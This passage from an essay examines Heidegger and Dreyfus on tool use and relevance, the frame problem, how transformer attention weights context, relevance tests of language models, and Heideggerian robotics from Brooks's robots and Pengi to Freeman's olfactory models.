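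The meaning of a narrower spread is also uncertain. *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems* (Favela, Amon and colleagues, including Chemero, 2021) notes that both wider and narrower spreads have accompanied poor health and performance in other studies. In the paper's experiment, blindfolded people used a wooden rod or a handheld device that vibrates more strongly near a surface to judge whether they could walk through a gap. With both tools, their movements showed correlations across timescales. The researchers take this as support for a single person-plus-tool system, but add that one such pattern would not be enough. Neither tool broke down, so the experiment doesn't bear on Heidegger's transition.

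Even if the experiments established that a person and a tool form a single system, they would not establish how the person experiences the tool. Heidegger is describing that experience, while interaction-dominance concerns how parts affect one another, so a person could be tightly coupled to a mouse and still be thinking about it. Meacham and Prado Casanova (2018), in *The Over-Extended Mind?*, accept that pink noise indicates interaction-dominance, but say that interaction-dominance may blur the boundary between person and device in experience and need not.

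### Tracking a bee that disappears

In *Bee-ing In the World*, Sanches de Oliveira, Riehm and Annand share the aim of testing descriptions of experience in the laboratory, but they reject the idea that a fault in a tool breaks up the system it forms with its user. They prefer to start from Merleau-Ponty, who describes the body and its surroundings as integrated whether or not a tool is involved.

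Ten students wore virtual-reality headsets and tried to keep the centre of their gaze on a "bee", a striped sphere that wandered along a semicircle in front of them. The trial had five periods of 12 seconds each. At first they could see and hear the bee. Then it became invisible and they had to follow its buzzing. Next, without warning, the program removed the directional information from the sound, so they could no longer tell where the bee was. The directional sound then came back, and finally the bee reappeared.

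The researchers applied detrended fluctuation analysis to the angle between the person's gaze and the bee. The *Hurst exponent*, which is closely related to α, averaged 0.33 with sight and sound, 0.52 with sound alone and 0.68 with no directional information, then 0.53 and 0.32 as the information returned. A value below 0.5 means that errors tend to reverse, as they would if someone quickly corrected them, and a value above 0.5 means that they tend to persist. The exponent rose here when things went wrong but fell in the mouse experiment. These results are compatible because this study measured the error in the task, while the mouse experiment measured the movement of the hand.

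They interpret the students who lost the bee as still searching for it, so the students' interaction with their surroundings had changed but had not broken down. Similarly, they say people moved the faulty mouse in ways that made sense as attempts to find out what was wrong. This is a good point, and it is closer to Heidegger than they suggest, since his carpenter also discovers the damaged hammer while working with it.

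The objection works less well against the details of the 2010 experiment. Sanches de Oliveira and colleagues describe the pointer as moving independently of the mouse, but according to the original paper, the pointer still roughly followed the mouse, and the flow of interaction became less complex but did not stop. The objection does undermine the further claim that the mouse ceased to be part of the system and became a problem for it. The 2011 reanalysis had already moved away from this claim, describing a single system that worked less fluidly during and after the disturbance.

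The bee experiment can't prove that interaction never breaks, either. There is always some angle between a person's gaze and the bee, so the analysis would return an exponent even if the person had fallen asleep. The theory assumes that people remain coupled to their surroundings, and the exponents describe how the coupling varies if that assumption is true.

### What the same signature would mean in a robot

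If a robot played the herding game and its movements showed pink noise that faded when the mouse failed, this would be weak evidence that the robot had a world in Heidegger's sense. Favela and colleagues list heartbeats and the World Wide Web among things that show similar patterns across scales, and nobody thinks a heart takes anything as equipment. An engineer could also add pink noise to the robot's motor commands and switch it off whenever a sensor detected a fault. Chemero's welding robot might acquire a long memory if its program adjusted each weld based on earlier misses, but this wouldn't make the welds matter to it.

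Slower counting is no better as a test, because a robot's slowdown would reflect how it shares its computing power. A robot that ran the game and the arithmetic on one processor might count more slowly when the game became harder, and adding a second processor would remove the slowdown.

We know from our own experience that a faulty tool can become conspicuous, so it is reasonable to connect people's slower counting with that experience. The 2010 paper says that there is no established correspondence between Heidegger's concepts and psychological measurements, and its predictions depend on added assumptions about attention and noise, which come from research on humans and other living things. Whether anything similar holds for a robot is the question at issue, so we can't answer it with these measurements. A robot without the signature might still have a world, since the signature could depend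 on human muscles and limits on attention.

The experiments also leave out much of what Heidegger says about breakdown. The herding game has a mouse, some dots and no wider job, so it can't show whether a failing tool makes people notice how the rest of a job depends on it. An experiment with several tools and a larger task could test this, for example by checking whether someone whose drill fails also puts away the screws and reorders the remaining work. Researchers could give the same kind of test to a robot, or to a software agent whose tools return errors. Unlike pink noise in the system's movements, the test would measure how far the system keeps track of how tools and tasks relate.

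## The argument that machines cannot tell what is relevant

A software agent whose drill fails halfway through a job has to work out what else the failure affects. The screws and the delivery date may matter, while the colour of the drill almost certainly doesn't. Dreyfus argued that programs built on stored facts can't make such selections in general, and that this failure shows they have no grasp of significance.

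AI researchers first met this difficulty as a puzzle in logic, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 and is now known as the *frame problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving it changes its position. Suppose a program paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. It can conclude that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because the rules leave open whether moving an object also changes its colour. A programmer can add a rule for each property an action leaves unchanged, but 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties could require nearly 100,000 such rules. Logicians later found compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless there is evidence of change, and the entry regards this narrow problem as more or less solved.

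Philosophers were interested in a wider frame problem, which is how a system determines which of the things it knows are relevant, and which it must revise, when something changes. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard must update its record of where the cup is. It can leave its record of the room temperature unchanged, but if a spoon was in the cup, it must update the spoon's location too. What else is relevant depends on the job. It matters that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that it can now reach the shelf underneath if it is cleaning the cupboard.

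### From function labels to a regress

Dreyfus developed his argument in the 1960s and restated it in 2007. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A hammer is a hammer through its relations to nails, boards, building and the skill of using it.
2. A program that stores a bare object with the label "used for hammering" has one more fact about the object. The label leaves out the hammer's place among other equipment.
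3. A programmer can store the missing relations as further facts, perhaps millions of them. The program must then select the few that bear on the present situation.
4. It could select them by using stored descriptions of typical situations, each listing what is normally relevant.
5. To pick the right description, the program must recognise which situation it is in. It has to do so from certain features, and which features count depends on the situation.
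6. So it needs another description to tell it which features to use, and then another to select that one, without end.
7. Therefore significance can't be assembled from facts.

Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the descriptions in step 4. He called them *frames*, although the frame problem isn't named after them. According to *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988), a frame represents a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party. Its top level holds what is always true of the situation. Lower levels have slots for details, which the program fills with default assumptions until it learns otherwise. The defaults for a party might include a cake with candles, so a little smoke near the table wouldn't be unusual. But a program that detects smoke has to choose between the party frame and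 a frame for house fires, and it can't use the party frame to make that choice.

Steps 2 and 7 concern what significance is, while steps 3 to 6 concern whether a program could find the right facts in time. A reader can accept either part without the other. A database can record that hammers go with nails and nails with boards, so step 2 alone doesn't show that a database can't capture the relations. Dreyfus would answer that the database still lacks the skill of hammering. Someone who accepts this could still think that a program might retrieve relevant facts very well.

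### The classroom and the racing bet

In one of Dreyfus's examples, people are working in a classroom. If it gets too warm, they feel drawn to open the windows. They ignore the chalk dust in the corners and the marks on the desks, but attend to the chalk marks on the blackboard. They also take it for granted that writing on the board won't affect the windows, even if they write "open windows".

A programmer could store a rule that windows matter when the temperature is above 25 degrees. The rule would fail during an exam with roadworks outside, and the chalk dust would matter after all if a pupil had asthma. The programmer can add these exceptions, but then the program needs a way to tell when each one applies.

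Dreyfus argues that people avoid the problem through experience. They respond to a change only if such changes have proved significant in the past, and treat everything else as unchanged unless their familiarity with the room suggests checking it. This resembles an engineering shortcut that the AI researcher Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, in which a program updates the parts of its record that an action has changed and leaves the rest alone. The main difference is that past experience determines what people check in Dreyfus's classroom, whereas the programmer determines what a traditional program checks.

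Relevance is harder to determine when betting on a horse race. Bettors usually consider a horse's age, jockey, past performance and competitors. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. Human bettors can recognise that such facts matter when they come across them. Dreyfus admits that this ability seems magical, since anything in our experience can turn out to be relevant to anything else.

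By 2007 Dreyfus no longer found it mysterious how people tell what is relevant. He used Freeman's model of the brain to argue that learning changes the brain so that relevant things draw our attention directly. This explains the classroom example better than the racetrack one. A bettor who has never heard of a horse with an allergy can still see at once why an allergy would matter, because she knows that allergies affect breathing and that racehorses need to breathe hard. Past encounters with allergic horses can't explain this, so some general knowledge must be at work, and Dreyfus doesn't explain how it comes to mind at the right moment.

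The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a similar worry, although he believed that thinking is largely computation over sentence-like representations. A computer can easily apply a rule to one sentence at a time, but deciding what to believe seems to depend on all of a person's beliefs, much as evidence from any field might bear on a scientific theory. Fodor wrote in 1983 that nobody had a computational method for this or any idea how to develop one. He later compared the difficulty to Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop thinking.

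Fast search doesn't remove Fodor's worry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can find every page containing both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second. But someone must first have thought that the two were worth looking up together.

### What the regress shows about stored rules

One reply is that people are also bad at telling what is relevant. Novice chess players miss consequences they have enough information to work out, so we could let a robot consider a limited number of facts and accept that it will make some mistakes. Fodor objected that this doesn't explain where to set the limit. His objection matters more for a theory of relevance than for building a useful robot, which only needs a limit that works about as well as ours.

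In *Hubert Dreyfus*, Brey (2001) separates two assumptions that Dreyfus attacked. The *psychological* assumption is that people think by manipulating symbols according to formal rules. The *epistemological* assumption is that formal rules could express everything people understand, even if people don't think with such rules. An engineer who wants to write common sense down as rules can drop the psychological assumption, but she needs the epistemological one. The regress is a problem for her because her rules would have to include rules for their own use.

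The regress depends on step 5, though, and in particular on the idea that recognising a situation always means consulting a description of it. A thermostat reacts to the temperature without consulting a description of cold rooms. People must also have some way of recognising situations that doesn't rely on a further description, or the regress would stop them too. So the argument shows that any system that handles relevance must at some point simply respond to its situation. It doesn't show that only a living body can do so. A machine might, if its response were flexible enough to deal with quarrelling jockeys as well as hot rooms. (Dreyfus thought that Brooks's robots and a program by the AI researcher Phil Agre lacked this flexibility, and so avoided the problem without solving it.)

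### Networks that learn from examples

By 1988, researchers had returned to neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer has written. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, cautiously welcomed them. They suggested that a child might learn how liquids behave by playing with them for several years and picking up typical responses to typical cases, without ever forming a theory of liquids. If networks could learn in this way, they might show that Heidegger was right that we can act intelligently in the world without a theory of it.

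Their doubt was about generalisation. A network must extend what it has learned to new cases of the same type, but there is more than one way to decide which cases are of the same type. Someone who continues the series 2, 4, 8 with 16 is doubling each number. Someone who continues it with 14 is adding 2, then 4, then 6. Neither has made a mistake, but most people find one answer more natural. Similarly, a network that gives an unexpected answer may have been following a different pattern. Designers can exclude unwanted patterns in advance, but then the network shows the designer's intelligence and may fail in a context she didn't foresee.

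Dreyfus and Dreyfus concluded that a network could learn humanlike associations from its own experience only if it shared our sense of what is appropriate. It would therefore require our needs, desires and emotions, and a humanlike body that could be injured. They added that it might also need the size and structure of a human brain. In 2007 Hubert Dreyfus wrote that detailed computer models of human bodies and brains had no chance of being realised.

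If this is read as a prediction about performance, language models are evidence against it. They have no needs or bodies like ours, yet they often continue a text, sort examples or apply an instruction to a new case much as a person would. The brothers did allow for such a case, since they distinguished between a network that learns from its own experience and one that a trainer teaches. A language model falls somewhere between the two. Nobody specifies its associations one by one, but it learns them from text written by people who already share a sense of what goes with what. The brothers underestimated how much of that sense a network could get from text, but their claim about a network that learns from its own experience remains largely untested.

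### How attention weights a context

Most current language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network that uses an operation called *attention*. Attention lets a model weight the same words differently depending on what it is processing. For each word or piece of a word, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. Roughly, the query represents the kind of information that is useful at the current position, each key represents the kind of information available from a word, and each value contains the information that the model passes on from that word.

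Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, gives the standard formula:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of each key. *QK*ᵀ compares queries with keys by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, which gives a score called the *dot product*. *Softmax* turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

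Suppose a model has to continue the text "The room is stuffy. Chalk covers the desk. Open the". To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only three of the earlier words and lists of four invented numbers, so √*d* is 2. The query at the last position is (2, 1, 0, 1). It already reflects "Open" because an earlier layer has passed that information on.

| Word | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
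|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stuffy | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.84 |
| chalk | (1, 0, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| desk | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

Each weight is the word's exponential divided by 23.8, the total of all three. (The weights add up to slightly less than 1 because of rounding.) The model mixes the three values in these proportions, so the result comes mostly from "stuffy", which makes "window" a likely next word.

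If "Clean" replaces "Open" and the query becomes (0, 0, 2, 0), the keys stay the same, but the dot products are now 0, 6 and 4, and the weights are about 0.04 for "stuffy", 0.71 for "chalk" and 0.26 for "desk". The chalk now matters most, and the stuffiness hardly matters at all. A real model does this many times in parallel and over many layers, with much longer lists. Training adjusts the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values.

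Many people take attention as an answer to Dreyfus. The model compares the current position with all the earlier words and weights them by rules it learned from examples, so it doesn't have to find a frame for stuffy classrooms before it can pick out the words that matter. Shakeri, who defends a Heideggerian view, grants that attention appears to pick out relevant features without an infinite regress.

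But attention only weights what is already in the model's input. If nobody mentions goldenrod, there is no word for the model to attend to, and the idea that a horse might have an allergy has to come from what training has stored elsewhere in the network. The formula also doesn't guarantee sensible weights. So the answer to the regress is learning, and attention is one way of applying what the network has learned. We have to test how well this works.

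### Tests of relevance in language models

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) tried to turn both problems into tests. In the frame problem test, the model acts as a city guide and receives ten facts, including a broken-down car, mimosas in bloom, train delays and a building that could collapse at any moment. It must say which facts affect the route to the library and which it can ignore. The prompt then adds that construction has closed a path near the café and that the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum.

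The grounding test describes an invented object, a "kluben", as warm, soft, elastic and light-absorbing. The model must imagine a story about it, say what its emotions might be like, and explain how its warmth relates to its absorption of light. Oka ran each test five times on 13 models (counting a compressed version of one model separately) without worked examples. GPT-4o graded every answer on six criteria, for a maximum of 60 points.

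| Model | Frame problem | Grounding problem |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 48.4 |
| Phi-3 | 28.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 50.2 |
| Phi-1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring the capacities these problems call for, but acknowledges that the scores depend on a single AI grader and need checking against human judgement. The grader, GPT-4o, also scored its own answers, although Oka replaced the models' names with numbers. It may also be unreliable, since it gave Phi-3 and its compressed version scores of 28 and 19 on the frame problem for answers that Oka describes as superficially the same in content.

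The frame test also leaves out much of the difficulty. The model has to sort ten candidate facts it is given, whereas the bettor has to notice a fact that nobody has listed. Dreyfus made the same complaint about the "micro-worlds" of early AI, where researchers decided in advance which few features could be relevant. The kluben test has a more basic problem. Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols to the things they are about, and kluben don't exist, so the test instead measures whether a model can write a coherent story from a description.

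A better test leaves the crucial fact unstated. In February 2026 people began sharing a question on social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) treats this as a modern frame problem. It is perhaps closer to a related puzzle, the *qualification problem* of listing everything that must be true for an action to work. *ProRAC* (2025) also finds this problem behind language models' errors.

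Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that when a model correctly says to drive to the car wash, it may have registered that the car must be there, or it may just favour driving. So they also asked questions without the hidden requirement, such as whether to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that tracks the requirement should change its answer.

They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. When the car needs washing, distance shouldn't matter. But in all seven models the preference for walking declined with distance in much the same way as for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need to bring the car only shifted the curve towards driving. Six of the models began to prefer driving at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh was right at every distance,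 mainly because it had only a weak preference for walking in the first place. The researchers measured each preference immediately after the question, before the models could write out any reasoning.

For a broader test, the researchers built 100 pairs of everyday scenarios that differ by a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp. A hidden requirement calls for the more demanding action in only one version of each pair. Human raters checked the pairs. The table gives results for four of the ten models, which were allowed to reason in their usual way.

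| | Chose the demanding action when required | Chose it when not required | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would have a perfect score on ordinary questions of this type, but it applied requirements that weren't there. The human scores are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select the scenarios. Even so, the best model did about as well as the raters. Stronger models have come out since, so the results are weak evidence of what current systems can't do.

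The surrounding text can also change a model's performance. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* raised one model's success on the car-wash question from 0% to 85% by making it reason in set steps. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same method reached 100% in a ten-line prompt but only 0–30% in a 60-line prompt of the kind companies use in their products. This looks like the frame problem again, since most of the 60 lines were presumably irrelevant to the question.

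### Computing relevance and caring about it

Shakeri grants the engineering success, so his case doesn't rest on such failures. He argues that attention "demands" relevance through dot products instead of caring about it. On his reading, the model treats words as present-at-hand objects with measurable properties. Softmax also places everything on a single scale, so one thing can only matter more or less than another. A model might be 60% confident in one interpretation and 40% in another, but in Shakeri's view it can't recognise that some situations call for commitment instead of a probability.

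The car-wash curves seem to support the point about a single scale, because the models weighed the need to bring the car against the distance when that need should have settled the matter. Softmax doesn't have to produce this result, however. If one score is far enough above the others, its weight is nearly 1 and the others have almost no influence. The best models' results on the paired scenarios also suggest that a system made of weighted sums can let one fact override the rest.

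The use of dot products also doesn't show that a model cares about nothing. Neuroscientists can describe a brain as cells that combine signals of different strengths, and nobody concludes from this that people don't care about anything. Shakeri considers a similar objection, that animals' brains may also be minimising errors. He replies that a zebra does so as a mortal creature with its survival at stake, while nothing is at stake for a model beyond its training objective. The argument therefore relies on a claim about mortality and needs, which the mathematics of attention doesn't establish.

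Shakeri sometimes treats a model's performance as evidence about whether it has a world of significance. Image generators have drawn trousers with three legs, which he takes as a sign that the generators inhabit no world in which trousers matter as equipment. But he also cites a technical explanation, that these models fit together small patches of an image without making the whole coherent. If a later model always drew two legs, Shakeri presumably wouldn't conclude that it had acquired a world, so three legs shouldn't count as evidence that a model lacks one.

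Dreyfus's original argument was that machines would fail to select what is relevant because nothing was significant to them, so he could treat their failures as evidence that they lacked significance. As models get better at selecting what is relevant, that evidence becomes weaker, but their success doesn't show that anything is significant to them. A language model may advise a teacher to open the window without ever having been too warm. A caretaker who gives the same advice over the phone isn't too warm at that moment either, but she has sat in stuffy rooms and knows what the teacher wants relief from. Higher scores on tests of relevance wouldn't settle whether a system can understand that heat matters to someone else when nothing matters to the system itself, because that is a question about care.

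## Programs and robots built on Heidegger's ideas

Dreyfus's regress applies to any system that has to search a store of facts for the relevant ones. From the mid-1980s, several researchers tried to build systems without such a store. Some of them worked at MIT's AI laboratory, which had long been hostile to Dreyfus. In March 1986, graduate students there invited him to give a talk, and he told them why they should study *Being and Time*.

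### Brooks's robots

At that time, a typical mobile robot scanned its surroundings, updated an internal map and computed a plan from the map before moving. *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (Hoffmann and Patni, 2025) gives the example of the Stanford Cart, which stopped to compute for a long time before every movement. Rodney Brooks, who also worked at the MIT laboratory, designed robots without an internal map.

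He built his robots in layers, each of which linked some sensors fairly directly to the motors. In an early robot called Allen, the bottom layer used sonar to steer away from anything close. The second layer made Allen wander, picking a new direction about every ten seconds, and the third found distant spots and steered toward them. All the layers ran at once. A higher layer could override a lower one, but the lower one kept working, so Allen still dodged people on its way across a room.

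Brooks's slogan was that "the best model of the world is the world itself". If someone moves a chair, a robot with a map must correct its map, but Allen has no map to correct. Brooks thought this was how his robots escaped the frame problem. Dreyfus had written something very similar to the slogan in 1972, but Brooks denied that he had got the idea from Heidegger.

The approach works best when everything relevant is within range of the sensors. A robot that has to fetch a spoon it sensed going into a cup needs some internal record of the spoon. Brooks allowed for partial models of this sort. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review named after his best-known paper, quotes his later complaint that critics took that paper to advocate no representation at all.

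Dreyfus approved of the robots' working without a map. Besides his complaint about fixed features, he objected that they don't learn. When a person gets to know a city, what she learns changes how the streets look to her, and she makes finer and finer distinctions between situations. Allen responds to a given sonar reading the same way on its thousandth trip as on its first. Brooks had left learning for later research.

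Brooks then moved from insect-like robots to a humanoid robot called Cog, which he and the philosopher Daniel Dennett hoped would speak and coordinate its hands and eyes. By 2007, according to Dreyfus, Cog had achieved none of its goals and was in a museum. He blamed the assumption that human intelligence is insect intelligence with more added. Dennett told him that the project had made progress but run short of graduate students, and Dreyfus answered that students wouldn't have left a project that was progressing. That is a poor argument, since students leave projects for many reasons, and Cog's end is weak evidence either way.

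### Pengi and the ice cubes

Phil Agre, a graduate student at the laboratory, set out to use Heidegger's ideas explicitly. He and David Chapman, who wrote most of the code, built a program that plays a video game. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) reports that the program engages in "complex, apparently planful activity" without explicit models of the world.

In the game, the player steers a penguin around a field of ice cubes while bees chase it. A bee kills the penguin by stinging it or by kicking an ice cube into it. The penguin can kill bees only by kicking ice cubes at them. A kicked cube slides until it hits something.

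A conventional program would give every bee and cube a name, such as BEE-34, and record where each one was. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, proposes *deictic representation* instead. (Words like "this" and "here" are deictic because what they refer to depends on who uses them and where.) A deictic representation picks out a thing by its relation to the agent and its role in what the agent is doing. Pengi has one for the-bee-I-am-attacking. If the penguin turns from one bee to another, the second bee fills that role, and whatever the designers built in for attacking bees applies to it straight away.

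The hyphenated phrases are labels for human readers, and Pengi doesn't store them. A bee counts as the-bee-I-am-attacking because Pengi's visual system is tracking it while the penguin manoeuvres around it.

Agre thinks people often work this way too. He was once drinking coffee outside a café and put his mug on his newspaper to stop it blowing away. When he later lifted the mug for a sip, the newspaper blew away. He had been treating the mug as both a cup and a paperweight without connecting the two roles. A program with a single record for the mug might have avoided the mistake.

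Pengi's visual system can put markers on things, follow them, and check simple spatial facts, such as whether the path between two things is clear. A fixed network of logic gates turns the results into joystick commands. The gates have no memory, so they can't hold a plan. Pengi's best trick starts when a bee isn't in line with any ice cube:

1. The visual system checks where a nearby cube would go if the penguin kicked it. It would slide along a clear path, hit a second cube and stop there, in line with the bee. The gates send the command to kick.
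2. While the cube slides, one marker follows it. A visual operation starts from that marker, moves ahead in the same direction and puts another marker on the first thing it meets. This is the-ice-cube-that-the-ice-cube-I-just-kicked-will-collide-with.
3. The cube stops. The visual system now finds a cube and a bee in line with a clear path between them, so the gates move the penguin behind the cube and kick it at the bee.

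The final kick depends only on what is on the screen at that moment. Pengi would make the same kick if a bee had left the cube there. If the bee it is aiming at flies off, it does something else. A planning program would go on to step two because it had finished step one, unless a separate check stopped it. Agre reports that Pengi played slightly better than he did and won from time to time.

### What Dreyfus learned from Pengi

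Agre drew "a rough analogy" with Heidegger, in which representing an object as BEE-34 corresponds to the present-at-hand and representing it by its role corresponds to the ready-to-hand. After rereading Agre's work, Dreyfus said that Agre had in one way understood readiness-to-hand better than Dreyfus himself had at the time of his talk. Dreyfus had still been thinking of a class of objects, whereas Pengi responds purely to functions.

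He still considered Pengi a dead end. A rule determines what Pengi does when a certain kind of cube is near the penguin, so it needs no skill and learns nothing from one game to the next. Agre and Chapman had also decided in advance everything that could be relevant in the game.

Agre had admitted much of this. He and Chapman chose Pengi's categories, and the program couldn't form new ones if the bees changed their flying habits substantially. He also wrote that Pengi "interacts continually with the world but it is not truly in the world", because it sees the whole board at once and nothing is ever behind it.

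A less obvious gap is that the significance was mostly in the designers' heads. Agre's representations have no internal parts, so nothing in the one for "the cup I am drinking from is empty" marks it as being about the same cup as "the cup I am drinking from is within reach". The designers understood how cubes, bees and clear paths relate to one another, and they wired the gates so that the penguin's moves fitted those relations well.

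Other critics doubted that the method would scale. Matthew Ginsberg had attacked "universal plans", which specify in advance what to do in every possible situation, and he extended the criticism to Pengi. Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that activity doesn't need plans at all. Agre later looked for the missing structure in the agent's environment. Agre and Horswill (1997) argue in *Lifeworld Analysis* that this environment includes conventions the agent keeps up, which make its tasks easier to compute. For example, a cook who always leaves dirty pans in the sink doesn't have to remember which pans are dirty. This is closer to Heidegger's workshop, where someone has put the tools in their places for a reason.

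Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores drew a different lesson from Heidegger in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). Winograd had written one of the most admired language programs of the 1970s but came to doubt that such programs understood anything. He and Flores recommended designing computers as equipment for people, anticipating how the users' work might break down. Flores's company sold an email program, The Coordinator, in which users labelled their messages with categories such as request or promise. Nobody claims that such a program uses anything itself, so none of the five differences between use and bare response applies to it.

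### Freeman's rabbits

Walter Freeman recorded electrical activity in the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives signals from the nose, as alert rabbits sniffed. He found that the information about a smell lay in a pattern involving every neuron in the bulb, rather than in a few neurons that detect the smell of foxes or carrots.

He explained the patterns with ideas from the mathematics of changing systems. The possible states of the whole bulb are like points in a landscape with several valleys, and the bulb's state changes like a ball rolling downhill. The bottom of a valley is an *attractor*, and the points from which the ball would roll there form its *basin*. A sniff puts the bulb in a starting state, from which it moves towards an attractor. When a hungry rabbit finds food, the connections between neurons that were active together get stronger, and a new valley forms.

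A toy network shows how learning one smell can change the response to another. It is far simpler than Freeman's model and belongs to a type that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. Take four switches, each on (+1) or off (−1), with a connection between every pair. To learn a pattern, multiply the values of each pair of switches and add the result to their connection. The height of a state, called its energy, is

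*E* = −Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the values of two switches, *w*ᵢⱼ is the connection between them, and the sum covers all six pairs. The network flips one switch at a time, and only if this lowers the energy.

| State of the switches | Energy after learning carrot | Energy after also learning fox |
|---|---|---|
| on, on, off, off (carrot) | −6 | −4 |
| on, off, on, off (fox) | 2 | −4 |
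| on, off, off, off (a faint smell) | 0 | 0 |

At first, the faint smell can only lead to carrot, because turning on the second switch is the only flip that lowers the energy. Once the network has learned fox, turning on the third switch lowers the energy just as much, so the same smell may lead to carrot or fox. The carrot valley has also become shallower, although nothing new has happened with carrots.

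Freeman observed a similar shift in rabbits. When a rabbit learned a new smell, its patterns for all the other smells changed too. He concluded that the patterns reflect what a smell means to the animal, not just which chemicals reached its nose. The chemical signal selects a valley and then, in his words, "is washed away".

Dreyfus took this to show how a brain could pick up significance directly. On his reading, the state of the rabbit's brain already reflects its past dealings with carrots, so when the rabbit sniffs one, it picks up that this can be eaten. It doesn't have to represent a carrot first and then look up what carrots are good for. Freeman also held that the landscape collapses and forms again with each sniff, which would let an animal switch quickly when a different situation becomes relevant. The model doesn't explain how the rabbit then gets to the carrot, so Dreyfus suggested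 adding reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which movements tend to lead to rewards.

I doubt that the shifting patterns show as much as he thought. They show that the bulb's response depends on the animal's history as well as on the smell. But the four switches' response also depends on their history, and nothing matters to them. Language models also store what they learn in shared connections, so training on one subject can alter their answers on another. If smells are significant to a rabbit, that is presumably due more to its hunger and fear than to the shape of the landscape. Dreyfus partly agreed, since he thought a computer version would also need a model of a body like ours.

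Freeman and his colleagues programmed versions of his model to sort patterns into classes and later, with Robert Kozma, to steer simulated robots. This work showed that the mechanism can learn and classify, but other methods became standard for both pattern classification and robot control. Research on smell has also found that neurons in the nose with the same type of receptor send their signals to the same few spots in the bulb, so the bulb's input is more like an orderly map of the stimulus than Dreyfus's summary suggests. Freeman could accept this, because his claim was about the pattern that forms after the input arrives.

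### Wheeler and the dispute over representation

Michael Wheeler argued in *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005) that a Heideggerian science of the mind was already under way in laboratories that study brains together with bodies and surroundings, whether or not the researchers had read Heidegger. Wheeler still allowed for what he called *action-oriented representations*. While an ordinary map might record a wall's coordinates for any purpose, an action-oriented representation would carry only something like "blocked on my left, so turn right". Such representations are sparse, centred on the agent, made for one kind of action and useful only in that context, much like Pengi's.

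Dreyfus called Wheeler's approach a step back from Brooks. He took Wheeler's statement of the frame problem, replaced "belief" with "representation", and asked how the system would find the representations that are relevant now. He thought that giving representations any role would bring the problem back, and that at our best we respond to a situation without them.

This charge is too broad, because the regress arises only when a program searches, and Pengi never does. Its representation the-bee-I-am-attacking becomes active because the visual system is tracking a bee. So a representation that the situation activates doesn't start a regress, at least while the agent stays within one kind of activity.

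Wheeler replied in *Cognition in Context* (2008) by splitting the frame problem in two. Within a context, he argued, an agent can rely on special-purpose links between perception and action, which may include representations. Moving between contexts is harder because there is no fixed list of contexts to prepare for. To explain how agents do it, he appealed to systems whose parts all influence one another continuously, and he agreed with Dreyfus that we can't usefully describe such systems in terms of representations. They therefore still disagree about familiar, well-practised activity. Both rely on this type of mechanism to explain changes of context, but neither could point to a machine that used it to cope with an open-ended range of situations.

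### Robots run by language and vision models

Recent robot builders have instead connected robots to models trained on huge amounts of text and images. At first, a language model only wrote the robot's plan. Then engineers used vision-language models to describe the scene in words, and other language models to write the code that moved the robot. Later systems such as Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) combined these steps in one network that turns images and an instruction into movements.

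Hoffmann and Patni call these robots "weakly embodied". They mean more by embodiment than having a body, because in animals the body's shape and materials also handle some of the sensing and control. The facets of a housefly's eye are packed more densely towards the front. This compensates for objects at the side sweeping past faster, so the same simple motion detector can serve the whole eye. Some machines can walk without a controller because the mechanics of their legs are enough.

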